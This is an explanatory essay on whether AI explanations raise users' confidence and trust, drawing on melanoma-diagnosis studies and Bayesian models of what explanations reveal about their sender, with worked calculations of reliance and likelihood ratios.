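# Whether explanations raise confidence in AI, and what they reveal about the sender

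## The question and its terms

An explanation is whatever answers a request for one, such as a doctor's account of why a child is in pain or a note under a recommended book that lists the reader's earlier purchases. People tend to believe a claim more once someone has explained it to them. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reviews the evidence for this and adds that explaining is a communicative act, so it also informs the listener about the speaker. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give explanations too. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make these systems intelligible, often cite users' trust as a reason to provide explanations. It is less clear whether people respond to a machine's reasons as they do to a person's, and whether they should.

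Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs. In one phase the clinicians saw only an AI system's diagnosis. In the next they also saw reasons for it, given as a short list of features, such as grey patterns or white lines, with the matching regions outlined on the image. The reasons raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the system by 17.52%. The diagnosis alone had raised their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on melanomas and on moles, from 66.2% unaided to 72.3%. Adding the reasons brought it to 73.2%, a difference well within chance.

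The two percentages make the effect look larger than it was. They appear to average the relative change image by image, which gives a lot of weight to low starting scores. The mean confidence score rose from about 7.5 to about 7.8, and mean trust from about 6.7 to about 7.0. The phases also came in a fixed order, so practice may account for part of the rise. Accuracy stayed flat in this study, but a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found balanced accuracy 2.8 percentage points higher with reasons than without.

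The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the reasons made the clinicians more confident, and the other is whether those reasons showed how the system reached its diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues built their system so that the reasons would at least partly show this. The network predicts each feature separately, and the program reports a melanoma when it detects two or more melanoma features, so the diagnosis is based on the features listed on the screen. The list does not explain how the network found a grey pattern in the pixels.

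Many other medical systems offer less, typically a heat map marking the region of the image that most influenced the output. Chanda and colleagues point out that if the map highlights the lower left of a mole and the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume the machine based its diagnosis on that feature, although the map doesn't show why the region mattered. She becomes more confident in the diagnosis but may be quite wrong about how the machine reached it.

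### Confidence, trust and reliance

The *sender* is the person or system that gives an explanation, here the diagnostic program, and the *receiver* is the person who gets it, here the clinician. The sender's *state of mind* is its beliefs, knowledge and goals. For an AI system, the phrase means the information and computation behind the output, and implies nothing about consciousness. An explanation is *faithful* when it correctly reports what produced the output. A *post-hoc explanation*, such as the heat map, comes after the answer and is meant to justify or describe it. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. A trace can still omit whatever drove the answer, so researchers have to test separately whether it is faithful.

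*Confidence in the claim* is how likely the receiver thinks a particular answer is to be right, for example that a given patient's mole is a melanoma. *Trust in the system* is a general expectation that the system performs well, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Source reliability* is the receiver's estimate of how likely the sender is to be right and honest. *Reliance* is acting on the system's answer, whether or not the receiver claims to trust the system. Tešić and Hahn had participants read a dialogue in which a character claims that quarantines ended the Black Death. Participants then used one slider to rate their confidence in the claim and another to rate the character's reliability on the subject.

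Confidence in a diagnosis, trust in the system and reliance on it can change separately, even in a single consultation. A clinician who overlooked a grey pattern until the program outlined it may become sure of this diagnosis because she can now see the pattern herself, while her opinion of the program stays the same. The melanoma data show a slight sign of this. In the phase with reasons, the screen also displayed how certain the system was. Clinicians were slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the system was uncertain (7.69 against 7.82), but their trust scores were practically identical. Trust can also rise without a change in reliance, because a clinician who already agreed with the system has no reason to change her decision. Agreement with the system rose by only 2.4 percentage points, to 79.5%. Reliance can also rise while trust stays the same, for instance if a hospital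 requires its staff to follow the program. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, notes that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

*Warranted confidence* is confidence that matches how often the answer is right, for reasons connected with its being right. The match alone is not enough. Suppose a clinician is 80% sure of every diagnosis from a program that is right 80% of the time. Her confidence matches the program's record, but it may come from the program's polished interface. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) discusses a very similar example. A developer with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and a good model, so the two tend to go together, but trust based on the interface would survive if the model got worse. The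 paper calls trust warranted only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. For the melanoma program, one would make the diagnoses worse while keeping the lists of features as plausible as before. If the clinicians stayed just as sure and followed the program just as often, their confidence, trust and reliance would be unchanged, but their trust would no longer be warranted.

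### What counts as a sufficient explanation

People call an explanation "sufficient" in at least three senses. It may be complete, omitting nothing that produced the answer; it may be long or detailed enough; or it may satisfy the receiver. Without qualification, *sufficient explanation* is best understood in the last sense. Such an explanation leaves the receiver with no further question, and it can do that even if it is incomplete or false. For example, the list "grey patterns, white lines" might satisfy a busy specialist but seem too brief to a trainee, and in both cases it omits the pixels behind the features.

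Questionnaire designers separate these meanings. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, list satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and completeness as distinct attributes, and define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces in full, has an item for each: the explanations "are satisfactory to me", "contain sufficient details" and "appear complete to me". The last item measures only whether an explanation appears complete to the user, who would need access to the computation to check that it is. In another item, users report whether they think the explanations let them judge when to trust the system. Tešić and Hahn cite the philosopher J. D. Trout's warning that a stronger sense of understanding need not mean better understanding.

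Most experiments test detail or satisfaction, probably because both are much easier to study. A researcher can lengthen a text, or have people rate it, without knowing anything about how the model works internally. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) reports a survey of the field in which usefulness and satisfaction were the most common measures for goals such as transparency and user trust.

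*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect that detail alone can have, because its experiment held the content of the explanations fixed. Participants predicted which university students would drop out, and saw the AI's reasons as coloured highlights, a bar chart or written text. All three formats gave the same information about how much each fact had counted. Participants with the written text deliberated four times as long as those with no explanation, and were much more likely to switch from their own answer to the AI's. The highlights had no significant effect on switching.

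Satisfaction has a different weakness as a measure, which is that people can be equally satisfied with explanations that lead to very different error rates. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, in several formats. A plain answer with little or no reasoning averaged 63 words, a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis 189, and a ranked list of five candidate diagnoses 209. The radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, but their error rates varied widely by format.

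### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Discrimination* is the receiver's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as distinct from a readiness to accept everything. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance and rejecting right ones under-reliance. To see why the distinction matters, suppose a program diagnoses 100 moles and gets 80 right. Each mole is either a melanoma or harmless, so a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis arrives at the right one. The first row of the table shows her decisions when she sees only the diagnoses, and the other rows show three ways reasons might change them.

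| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Reasons make only right answers more convincing | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Reasons make only wrong answers more convincing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Reasons make all answers more convincing | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 76 |

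Adding reasons raises acceptance from 70 to 80 in every case, but the resulting number of correct decisions ranges from 60 to 80. A researcher who recorded only the acceptance rate could not tell a helpful explanation from a harmful one.

In the bottom row, the clinician accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Both rates are ten points higher than before, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She still makes six more correct decisions, because the program is usually right. In general, let *p* be the share of answers that are right, and let *h* and *f* be the rates at which she accepts right and wrong answers. Her acceptance rate is *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and her accuracy in a two-way choice is *ph* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Raising both *h* and *f* by *d* changes accuracy by (2*p* − 1)*d*, so accuracy improves whenever the program is right more than half the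 time. Better accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that the explanations helped her to tell good advice from bad.

Real figures show the same patterns. In the melanoma study, agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9% when reasons were present. The rise could be due to chance, but it is not reassuring. In the student drop-out study by Spillner and colleagues, when the AI contradicted participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among those who had no experience with AI and read the text explanations, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%. These last two figures come from a descriptive breakdown of subgroups and should be read with some caution, but they suggest that the text gave these participants almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

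Spitzer and colleagues found a wider spread. When the model's top choice was wrong, radiologists given the list of five diagnoses followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the step-by-step argument, they followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, which was much better than with the list but no better than with the plain answer (25% to 31%).

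Common measures miss all this. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Neither depends on who was right, as Raees and Papangelis point out, and agreement also counts cases where the user would have given the same answer anyway. Better measures start from the user's own first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Across all of Spillner and colleagues' participants, these were 48% and 66%.

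Discrimination also differs from *calibration*, the match between average confidence and average accuracy. A clinician who is 80% sure of every diagnosis from a program that is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help separate the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes this distinction for language models' own confidence, which can match a model's average accuracy without indicating which answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) applies it to users as well, and measures separate gaps in calibration and discrimination between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own.

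### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model can show what a rational receiver may infer if the sender meets certain assumptions, but not whether real people and real senders behave that way. Experiments between people isolate the effect of explaining, but only with human senders. In experiments with decision aids and language models, the researcher knows the right answers and so can fill in the whole accept/reject table, but these experiments are weaker on realism. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants and 7 simulated the AI. Workplace studies have real stakes, but often no agreed right answer and no random assignment. Surveys record what people say about their trust, and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is limited to what those studies measured. Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the computation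 behind the output. They need no receiver, so they can show that an explanation misdescribes the computation, but not whether anyone believed it.

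## Theory of what an explanation reveals about its sender

Anyone who explains an event leaves out most of its causes. A house may burn down because it had a thatched roof, the weather had been dry and air contains oxygen, but the owner will probably mention only the roof. Her choice depends on what she knows, what she finds unusual and what she wants her listener to learn. A listener who understands how people make this choice can reason backwards from it to learn something she never stated.

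*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) illustrates this with a flatmate, Suzy, who has to pass tests in both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. You know she is strong in one subject and weak in the other, but you have forgotten which. When she tells you she got in because she passed anatomy, you would probably conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so.

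Either anatomy or physiology could be the weak subject, so you consider what Suzy would have said in each case. People tend to mention the test they might have failed rather than the one they were sure to pass. Citing anatomy is therefore much more natural if anatomy was the weak subject, and you shift your opinion toward that possibility. This requires only a general expectation that people say sensible and helpful things, and a sense of when it is appropriate to say "this happened because of that".

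Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Let *B* be a belief that the sender may hold and *E* the explanation she gives. Then

P(*B* | *E*) = P(*E* | *B*) P(*B*) / [P(*E* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*E* | not-*B*) P(not-*B*)]

Here P(*B*) is the probability, before the receiver hears the explanation, that he assigns to the sender holding the belief. P(*E* | *B*) is the chance that she would give this explanation if she held the belief, and P(*E* | not-*B*) is the chance that she would give it if she didn't. If Suzy is four times as likely to cite anatomy when she considers it her weak subject, her remark multiplies the odds that she does consider it weak by four. If she would have cited anatomy either way, perhaps because that result arrived last, the right-hand side reduces to P(*B*) and you learn nothing about how she rates her anatomy.

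The receiver also has to assume that the sender knows the relevant facts, is trying to help, and uses "because" in the usual way. The sender may not be trying to help if they want to deceive the receiver or sell them something.

### Two experiments on backward inference

Backward inference works only if people choose causes in a regular way, and psychologists had already found one such regularity. People tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome requires two causes together, and the normal one when either would have been enough. "Abnormal" can mean statistically rare or contrary to a rule. Kirfel and colleagues asked whether listeners use this pattern.

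Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, watched short animations. In one, balls A and B each rolled towards a blocker. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. Both balls got through, and a third ball, E, then went through a gate. E needed a hit from both balls in one setup and from only one in the other. A second animation used a broken rule instead of a rare event. Two employees walked into an office and set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. The detector responded either to two people together or to anyone.

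Each participant first acted as a speaker, choosing between two explanations of the scene, such as "because ball A went through" and "because ball B went through". Then, as a listener, they learned that Ben, a fictional participant, had watched a scene of the same kind and chosen one of the two explanations. They used a slider to indicate which of two scenes they thought Ben had seen.

In Experiment 1, listeners knew whether the outcome required both causes, but not which cause was abnormal. Of 210 recruits, 154 passed the comprehension checks. As speakers, 89% of them cited the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary, compared with 32% when either was enough. As listeners, they gave ratings from 0 to 100, where 100 meant they were certain that Ben's cause was the abnormal one and 50 meant "unsure". The mean rating was 84.6 when both causes were necessary and 41.4 when either was enough.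 The gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, and causal structure accounted for roughly 32% of the variance in the ratings. Whether the abnormal cause was rare or forbidden made no detectable difference.

Experiment 2 reversed the problem. Listeners now knew which cause was abnormal, but the picture hid the part that showed whether the outcome required both causes. Of 213 recruits, 143 passed the checks. When Ben cited the abnormal cause, listeners leaned towards thinking both causes were necessary, with a mean of 74.1 out of 100. When he cited the normal cause, the mean was 27.3. The gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, and Ben's choice accounted for roughly 36% of the variance.

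The table shows what a perfect Bayesian listener, starting from even odds, would have concluded from the choices the same people made as speakers. In Experiment 2, for instance, speakers cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both causes were necessary and 33% of the time when either sufficed. After hearing the abnormal cause, a listener should therefore put the probability that both were necessary at 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or 0.725.

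| What the listener knew or heard | What the listener had to judge | Bayes' rule, as a percentage | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes were necessary | Was the cited cause abnormal? | 89 | 84.6 |
| Either cause sufficed | Was the cited cause abnormal? | 32 | 41.4 |
| Ben cited the abnormal cause | Were both causes necessary? | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Ben cited the normal cause | Were both causes necessary? | 16 | 27.3 |

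The 16% in the last row differs from the 27.5% that Kirfel and colleagues published. They conclude that their listeners came very close to Bayes' rule in both conditions of Experiment 2. But 27.5% is 100% minus 72.5%, and 72.5% is the chance that either cause sufficed after Ben has cited the *abnormal* one. For the normal cause, the relevant shares are 13% and 67%, and 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) is about 0.16. Listeners moved in the right direction in every row, but in three of the four they moved less than the rule requires. A slider position only roughly represents a probability, so the smaller discrepancies mean little.

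Listeners also seem to have drawn on their own habits as speakers. When giving explanations in Experiment 2, 80 of the 143 participants followed the usual pattern of switching causes when the structure changed. Another 44 cited the abnormal cause both times, and 16 cited the normal one both times. The difference between hearing an abnormal and a normal cause was 59 points among the 80 who switched, but only about 31 points in each of the other two groups. This is consistent with people interpreting an explanation by imagining what they would have said.

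People can therefore misread each other in this way too. If Ben always cites the abnormal cause, his choice carries no information about whether both causes were necessary. A listener who switches between causes in her own explanations, and doesn't know that Ben never does, would still draw a fairly confident conclusion from his choice.

The task was also easier than ordinary conversation. Ben had only two explanations to choose from, and participants had just made the same choice themselves. The analysis excluded 27% of recruits in one experiment and 33% in the other, so the results describe only people who understood the setup perfectly. More importantly, listeners judged which scene Ben had seen, not what he believed. Ben had watched the whole scene, so his beliefs presumably matched the facts, whereas a sender outside the laboratory can be wrong.

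### From the sender's belief to the facts

Suppose that a machine in a factory stopped because the voltage dipped while a safety door was open. Both were necessary, and one of the two is an unusual event in this factory. The technician tells you that the machine stopped because the voltage dipped. You would like to know whether the dip was the unusual event, and you start at 0.5. A technician who thinks that it was cites the dip with probability 0.8. One who thinks that the open door was the unusual event cites the dip with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives

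P(belief | explanation) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

So far you have learned something about the technician. To learn about the factory, you also need to know how often she is right about such things. Suppose that it is 90% of the time, whichever of the two she believes. The dip was unusual if she thinks so and is right, or if she thinks the opposite and is wrong:

P(fact | explanation) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

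If she is right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. You are as sure of what she believes as before, but you have learned very little about the voltage.

If *b* is the probability that she holds the belief and *r* is how often she is right, then, starting from even odds, the probability of the fact is ½ + 2(*b* − ½)(*r* − ½). If either *b* or *r* is ½, the probability stays at ½. You therefore learn nothing about the voltage from an expert technician who cites causes at random, or from one who reveals exactly what she thinks but is right only half the time. When both *b* and *r* are at least ½, your confidence in the fact cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

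In this example, the technician's explanation is evidence about the factory only because her words depend on her beliefs, and her beliefs depend, more or less reliably, on the facts. If you already knew exactly what she believed, you would learn nothing more about the factory from her choice of words. The exception is a receiver who can check the explanation himself, for instance by reading the voltage log. Like the clinician who could see the outlined grey pattern for herself, he doesn't have to take the sender's word.

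### What the sender assumes about the receiver

The listener in Kirfel's account asks what it would have been appropriate to say, and need not consider whether the speaker had him in mind. But people usually adapt their explanations to the listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard include this in a three-agent model in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*.

The simplest agent is a literal listener. When he hears "the house burned down because of the thatch", he rules out every causal story in which the thatch played no part, and leaves the relative odds of the remaining stories as they were. The second agent is a speaker who anticipates this. For each thing she could say, she works out what the literal listener would then do and how well it would turn out for him, and she subtracts a cost for long or difficult wording. The probability that she chooses statement *m* is proportional to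 exp(β[*U*(*m*) − Cost(*m*)]), where *U* is the expected benefit to the listener and β measures how consistently she picks the best option. The third agent is a pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

P(situation | *m*) ∝ P(situation) × P(speaker says *m* | situation)

This is the same backward inference as before, except that the speaker's aims now determine how likely she is to say each thing.

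In the paper's example of the thatched house, Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know which of these can cause a fire. Under an influential definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, an explanation must cite something the receiver did not already know. "It had a thatched roof" doesn't meet this requirement, but it is still a good answer for Bob because he learns from it that thatch can cause a fire.

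Suppose that the fire required both the thatch and the drought, and that Bob has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. Mentioning either cause would be equally informative about what happened, but mentioning the thatch is more useful because it bears directly on his decision. Now suppose the speaker thinks Bob is just as likely to be deciding whether to move away from a drought-prone area. If he has no prior opinion about what caused the fire, the two answers are equally useful. If he already knows that drought contributed, mentioning the thatch is more useful because it tells him something he doesn't know. The speaker's choice of answer therefore reveals something about what she thinks Bob knows and cares about.

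A speaker often doesn't know what her listener will do with an explanation. Harding and colleagues represent this case with a game in which the listener picks one cause to change and scores a point whenever changing it would change the outcome. Suppose one cause is present 20% of the time and the other 80%. If the outcome requires both, changing the rare cause makes a difference whenever the common one is present, or 80% of the time, while changing the common cause makes a difference only 20% of the time. If either cause suffices, changing the common cause makes a difference whenever the rare one is absent, again 80% of the time, while changing the rare cause makes a difference only 20% of the time. A helpful speaker should therefore point to the rare cause when both are necessary and to the common cause when either suffices, which is what people do.

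The model explains the direction of the pattern better than its strength. If the explanations are equally easy to word and no causal structure is favoured at the start, the model predicts that the two preferences will be equally strong. In Experiment 1, however, 89% of speakers cited the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary, while only 68% cited the normal cause when either sufficed. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that speakers also mention abnormal events because listeners are less likely to know about them. That seems plausible, but Harding's paper is purely theoretical and offers no new data to test it.

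The speaker in Harding's model starts with a given picture of what her listener knows. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the speaker, Alice, has to work this out from the behaviour of her listener, Bob. When Bob asks why something happened, his question suggests that the event surprised him, so his picture of the world must have made it unlikely. Events he let pass without comment probably did not surprise him. Alice combines the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule to infer what Bob is likely to have got wrong. She then chooses the statement that best corrects his picture, taking into account what might confuse him later and applying penalties for length and for telling him what he already knows.

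To test the model, the researchers recruited 100 people on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and excluded five who had misunderstood most of the scenarios. Participants saw a map of a small town in which Alice was taking Bob to buy a snack. Main Street might be closed for a parade, one of the two shops might be shut, the bank workers might be on strike, and Alice might need cash. On the way, Bob asked why they were going in that direction, and participants ticked the statements that Alice should use in reply. Across 15 scenarios, the model's predictions of how often people would choose each statement fitted their choices with an *r*² of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit.

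Chandra and colleagues then removed parts of the model one at a time. The fit fell to 0.51 without the penalty for telling Bob what he already knows, and to 0.81 without Alice's concern for his future confusion. It was still 0.86 when Alice inferred nothing from Bob's behaviour and assumed that he expected an ordinary day.

This last result is awkward for the theory. People evidently avoid saying what their listener already knows, but in this task, assuming an average listener fit participants' answers almost as well as inferring what Bob in particular knew. The difference was clearer in individual scenarios. In one, Bob walks east without comment and asks why only when Alice turns south. He would probably have spoken up earlier if he hadn't known that the western shop was closed, so participants preferred to tell him that Alice did not need cash. Still, the researchers fitted every version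 of the model to the same answers they used to judge it, so a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence either way.

All the participants in this study were choosing explanations, so it cannot show how a real Bob would have interpreted them. Chandra and colleagues discuss his reaction in theory. If Alice tells Bob something obvious, he may infer that she thinks he is ignorant. That can embarrass him and make him doubt whether she has understood his question.

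### When the sender is an AI system

A receiver has to estimate P(*E* | *B*). When the sender is a stranger, the obvious basis for the estimate is oneself, and the participants in Kirfel's experiments appear to have used it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people do the same with an AI system. Before they see an explanation, they expect the system to judge as they would. When they see one, they compare it with the explanation they would have given.

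Their test case was an image classifier that labels photographs, with a heat map for each label. A person sees a photograph *x* and a heat map *e*, and has to guess which of two labels the AI chose. The theory gives the probability of label *c* as

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ P(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*)

The last term is the person's guess without a heat map. The middle term equals λ exp[−λ(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the similarity between the AI's map and the map the person would draw to justify label *c*. The number λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a label, and it is the only quantity the researchers adjusted to fit the data.

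Suppose a photograph shows both a toaster and a quill, and a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI said "toaster" and a 30% chance that it said "quill". He then sees a heat map that highlights an area very similar to the one he would mark for "quill" (*s* = 0.9) and rather unlike the one he would mark for "toaster" (*s* = 0.3). If λ is 3, this map is exp(1.8), or about six, times as likely if the AI said "quill" as if it said "toaster". The odds on "quill" rise from 3:7 to about 2.6:1, so its probability rises from 30% to 72%.

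Yang and colleagues measured each part of the formula separately. One group of participants guessed the AI's labels from the photographs alone, which gave P(*c* | *x*). Other participants outlined the regions they thought important for a given label, and the average of these outlines served as the map a person would expect. A further group guessed the labels while seeing the AI's heat maps, and the theory had to predict their answers. The AI had labelled 30 of the 89 photographs correctly and 59 wrongly. Each guess was between the correct label and a wrong one, which was the AI's own label where it had made a mistake and its second choice where it had been right.

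Across photographs, the theory's predictions had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, where 1 would mean that both put the photographs in the same order. The predictions got worse when the researchers used a less natural measure of similarity, or a curve that did not fall steadily as the mismatch grew. This is good evidence that the theory describes how people in general read heat maps, but weaker evidence that each person projects his *own* beliefs, because the expected labels and the outlines were averages from other participants.

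The correlation also measures only how well the theory predicts people's conclusions, which can be predictable and still wrong. In the formula, P(*e* | *c*, *x*) is the probability that the *receiver* would give this explanation, but a sound inference would use the probability that the AI's explanation software would produce it. The theory thus explains fairly well why a dermatologist would assume that the AI flagged a mole for the same reason she suspects it when the heat map looks like the one she would have drawn.

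*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that people make sense of behaviour with everyday concepts, which they also apply to AI systems. Whether an explanation succeeds therefore depends on what the receiver understands from it as well as on what it contains. If a method of explanation leaves out something people use to make sense of behaviour, as a heat map leaves out reasons, the receiver is more likely to misunderstand the system.

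The obvious objection to treating an AI system like Suzy or the technician is that it does not necessarily choose its words as a person does. When a person leaves something out, she may have thought it obvious or unimportant. A heat map comes from a fixed calculation that does not depend on who will look at it, so its blank areas do not show what anyone took for granted. Similarly, a program that always prints the two features with the highest scores leaves out the third however much it mattered, so the user cannot infer the third feature's importance from its omission.

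Language models are a harder case because they use different words in different situations, as they have learned to do from human writing. A model may well cite abnormal causes in the situations where people would, and its readers could draw correct conclusions about causal structure simply because the wording follows human custom. But that custom reflects how people usually describe such events, and it may have no connection with the computation behind a particular answer. Only tests on the model itself can show whether the two are connected.

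The factory example shows the error in the calculation. Suppose a monitoring system replaces the technician. Its "belief" is the information it holds about which event was unusual, and that information is right 90% of the time. The system reports that the machine stopped because the voltage dipped. The table gives the correct conclusion for three ways the system might choose which cause to cite.

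| Habit of the system | Cites the dip if it has the dip as unusual | Cites the dip if it has the door as unusual | P(it has the dip as unusual) | P(the dip was unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites causes as a person does | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Usually cites the dip regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prefers the normal cause | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.26 |

A user who interprets the system as he would a person arrives at 0.74 in every row. In the second row he has learned nothing but thinks he has learned a good deal, and in the third he believes the opposite of what the evidence supports. Better information inside the system would increase his error in the third row. If that information were right 100% of the time, he would arrive at 0.8 when the correct figure was 0.2.

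Inferences about what the sender thinks of the receiver fail for a similar reason. When a colleague skips a step, you may gather that she expects you to know it. You can't infer this when the step is skipped by a system that has made no estimate of what you know. Nor can you take such a system's silence about a risk as a sign that the risk is small, as you reasonably might with a colleague.

Backward inference from an AI's explanations may still be possible, since the sender's habits do not have to be human ones. Kirfel and colleagues point out that if everyone's preferences were reversed, so that people cited normal causes where they now cite abnormal ones, listeners could still make all the same inferences. For this to work, the sender must have a stable habit that the receiver knows. In the third row of the table, a user who knew that the system prefers normal causes would correctly arrive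 at 0.26. He could learn this preference from experience, but only if he regularly found out afterwards which event had been the unusual one.

The alternative is to build a system that selects its explanations in the way people already expect. Chandra and colleagues describe such a tool for programmers puzzled by the programming language JavaScript. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists gives an empty piece of text, where most languages would report an error. When a programmer asks why, the tool searches for a mistaken version of the language's rules that would have given a different result, and treats this as the programmer's probable misconception. It then states the rule that corrects it, in this case that the plus sign turns anything other than numbers into text and joins the pieces. A programmer who infers from this answer that the tool treated her as unaware of the rule would be right,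 because the tool selected the answer on that basis.

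## Theory of when an explanation justifies more confidence

An explanation justifies more confidence in an answer only if the sender is more likely to give that explanation when the answer is right than when the answer is wrong. If an AI system produces equally good arguments for its right and wrong answers, a good argument is not evidence that the answer is right.

Bayes' rule, which served above to infer a sender's beliefs, also shows how far confidence in the answer should move. The simplest form uses odds. For an explanation *E*,

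P(right | *E*) / P(wrong | *E*) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(*E* | right) / P(*E* | wrong)]

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Confidence should rise if the ratio is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and fall if it is below 1.

If an AI system is right 70% of the time, the odds that any given answer is right are 7 to 3. If its user finds the explanations convincing for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, and a convincing explanation should raise her confidence from 70% to only about 72%. If she finds them convincing for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3 and her confidence should rise to 87.5%. The table works through both cases for 1,000 answers. Its last two rows assume that each question has only two possible answers, as with the moles.

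| | Convincing for 90% of right and 80% of wrong answers | Convincing for 90% of right and 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing explanation | 630 | 630 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | 240 | 90 |
| Justified confidence after a convincing explanation | 72.4% | 87.5% |
| Justified confidence after an unconvincing one | 53.8% | 25% |
| Correct decisions if she accepts every answer | 700 | 700 |
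| Correct decisions if she accepts only convincing ones | 690 | 840 |

In the first case, the user does slightly worse by rejecting the answers with unconvincing explanations, because even those answers are right more often than not. Unless she has information of her own, she should still accept every answer, though the explanations should change how confident she is in each. In the second case, rejecting the answers with unconvincing explanations removes 210 of the 300 wrong answers, along with 70 right ones.

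The rises and falls in confidence must also balance. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, justified confidence is 70% in both cases, because the system is right 70% of the time. A user who starts at 70% and becomes more confident after every explanation is therefore making a mistake. A higher average is an improvement only for users who had underestimated the system.

The likelihood ratio depends on the receiver as well as the sender. A specialist may find most explanations for wrong answers unconvincing, while a patient finds nearly all of them convincing, so the same set of explanations can justify a large change in confidence for the specialist and almost none for the patient. Neither can tell the ratio from the explanation alone, because they would also need to know which answers were wrong and how convincing those had seemed. People have little reason to investigate an answer that has already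 convinced them.

### Revising belief in the claim and in its source

The calculation above assumes that the user knows how often the system is right. With an unfamiliar sender, people have to judge reliability partly from what the sender says. A stranger who makes a sensible claim seems better informed than one who makes an absurd claim. In two well-known models from philosophy, one report changes both the receiver's belief in the claim and his estimate of the source's reliability.

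Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed the simpler model in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose answers have no connection with the truth. Let *h* be the probability the receiver gives the claim beforehand, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomiser would affirm the claim. If the source affirms it,

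P(claim | report) = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / {*h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*}

P(reliable | report) = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

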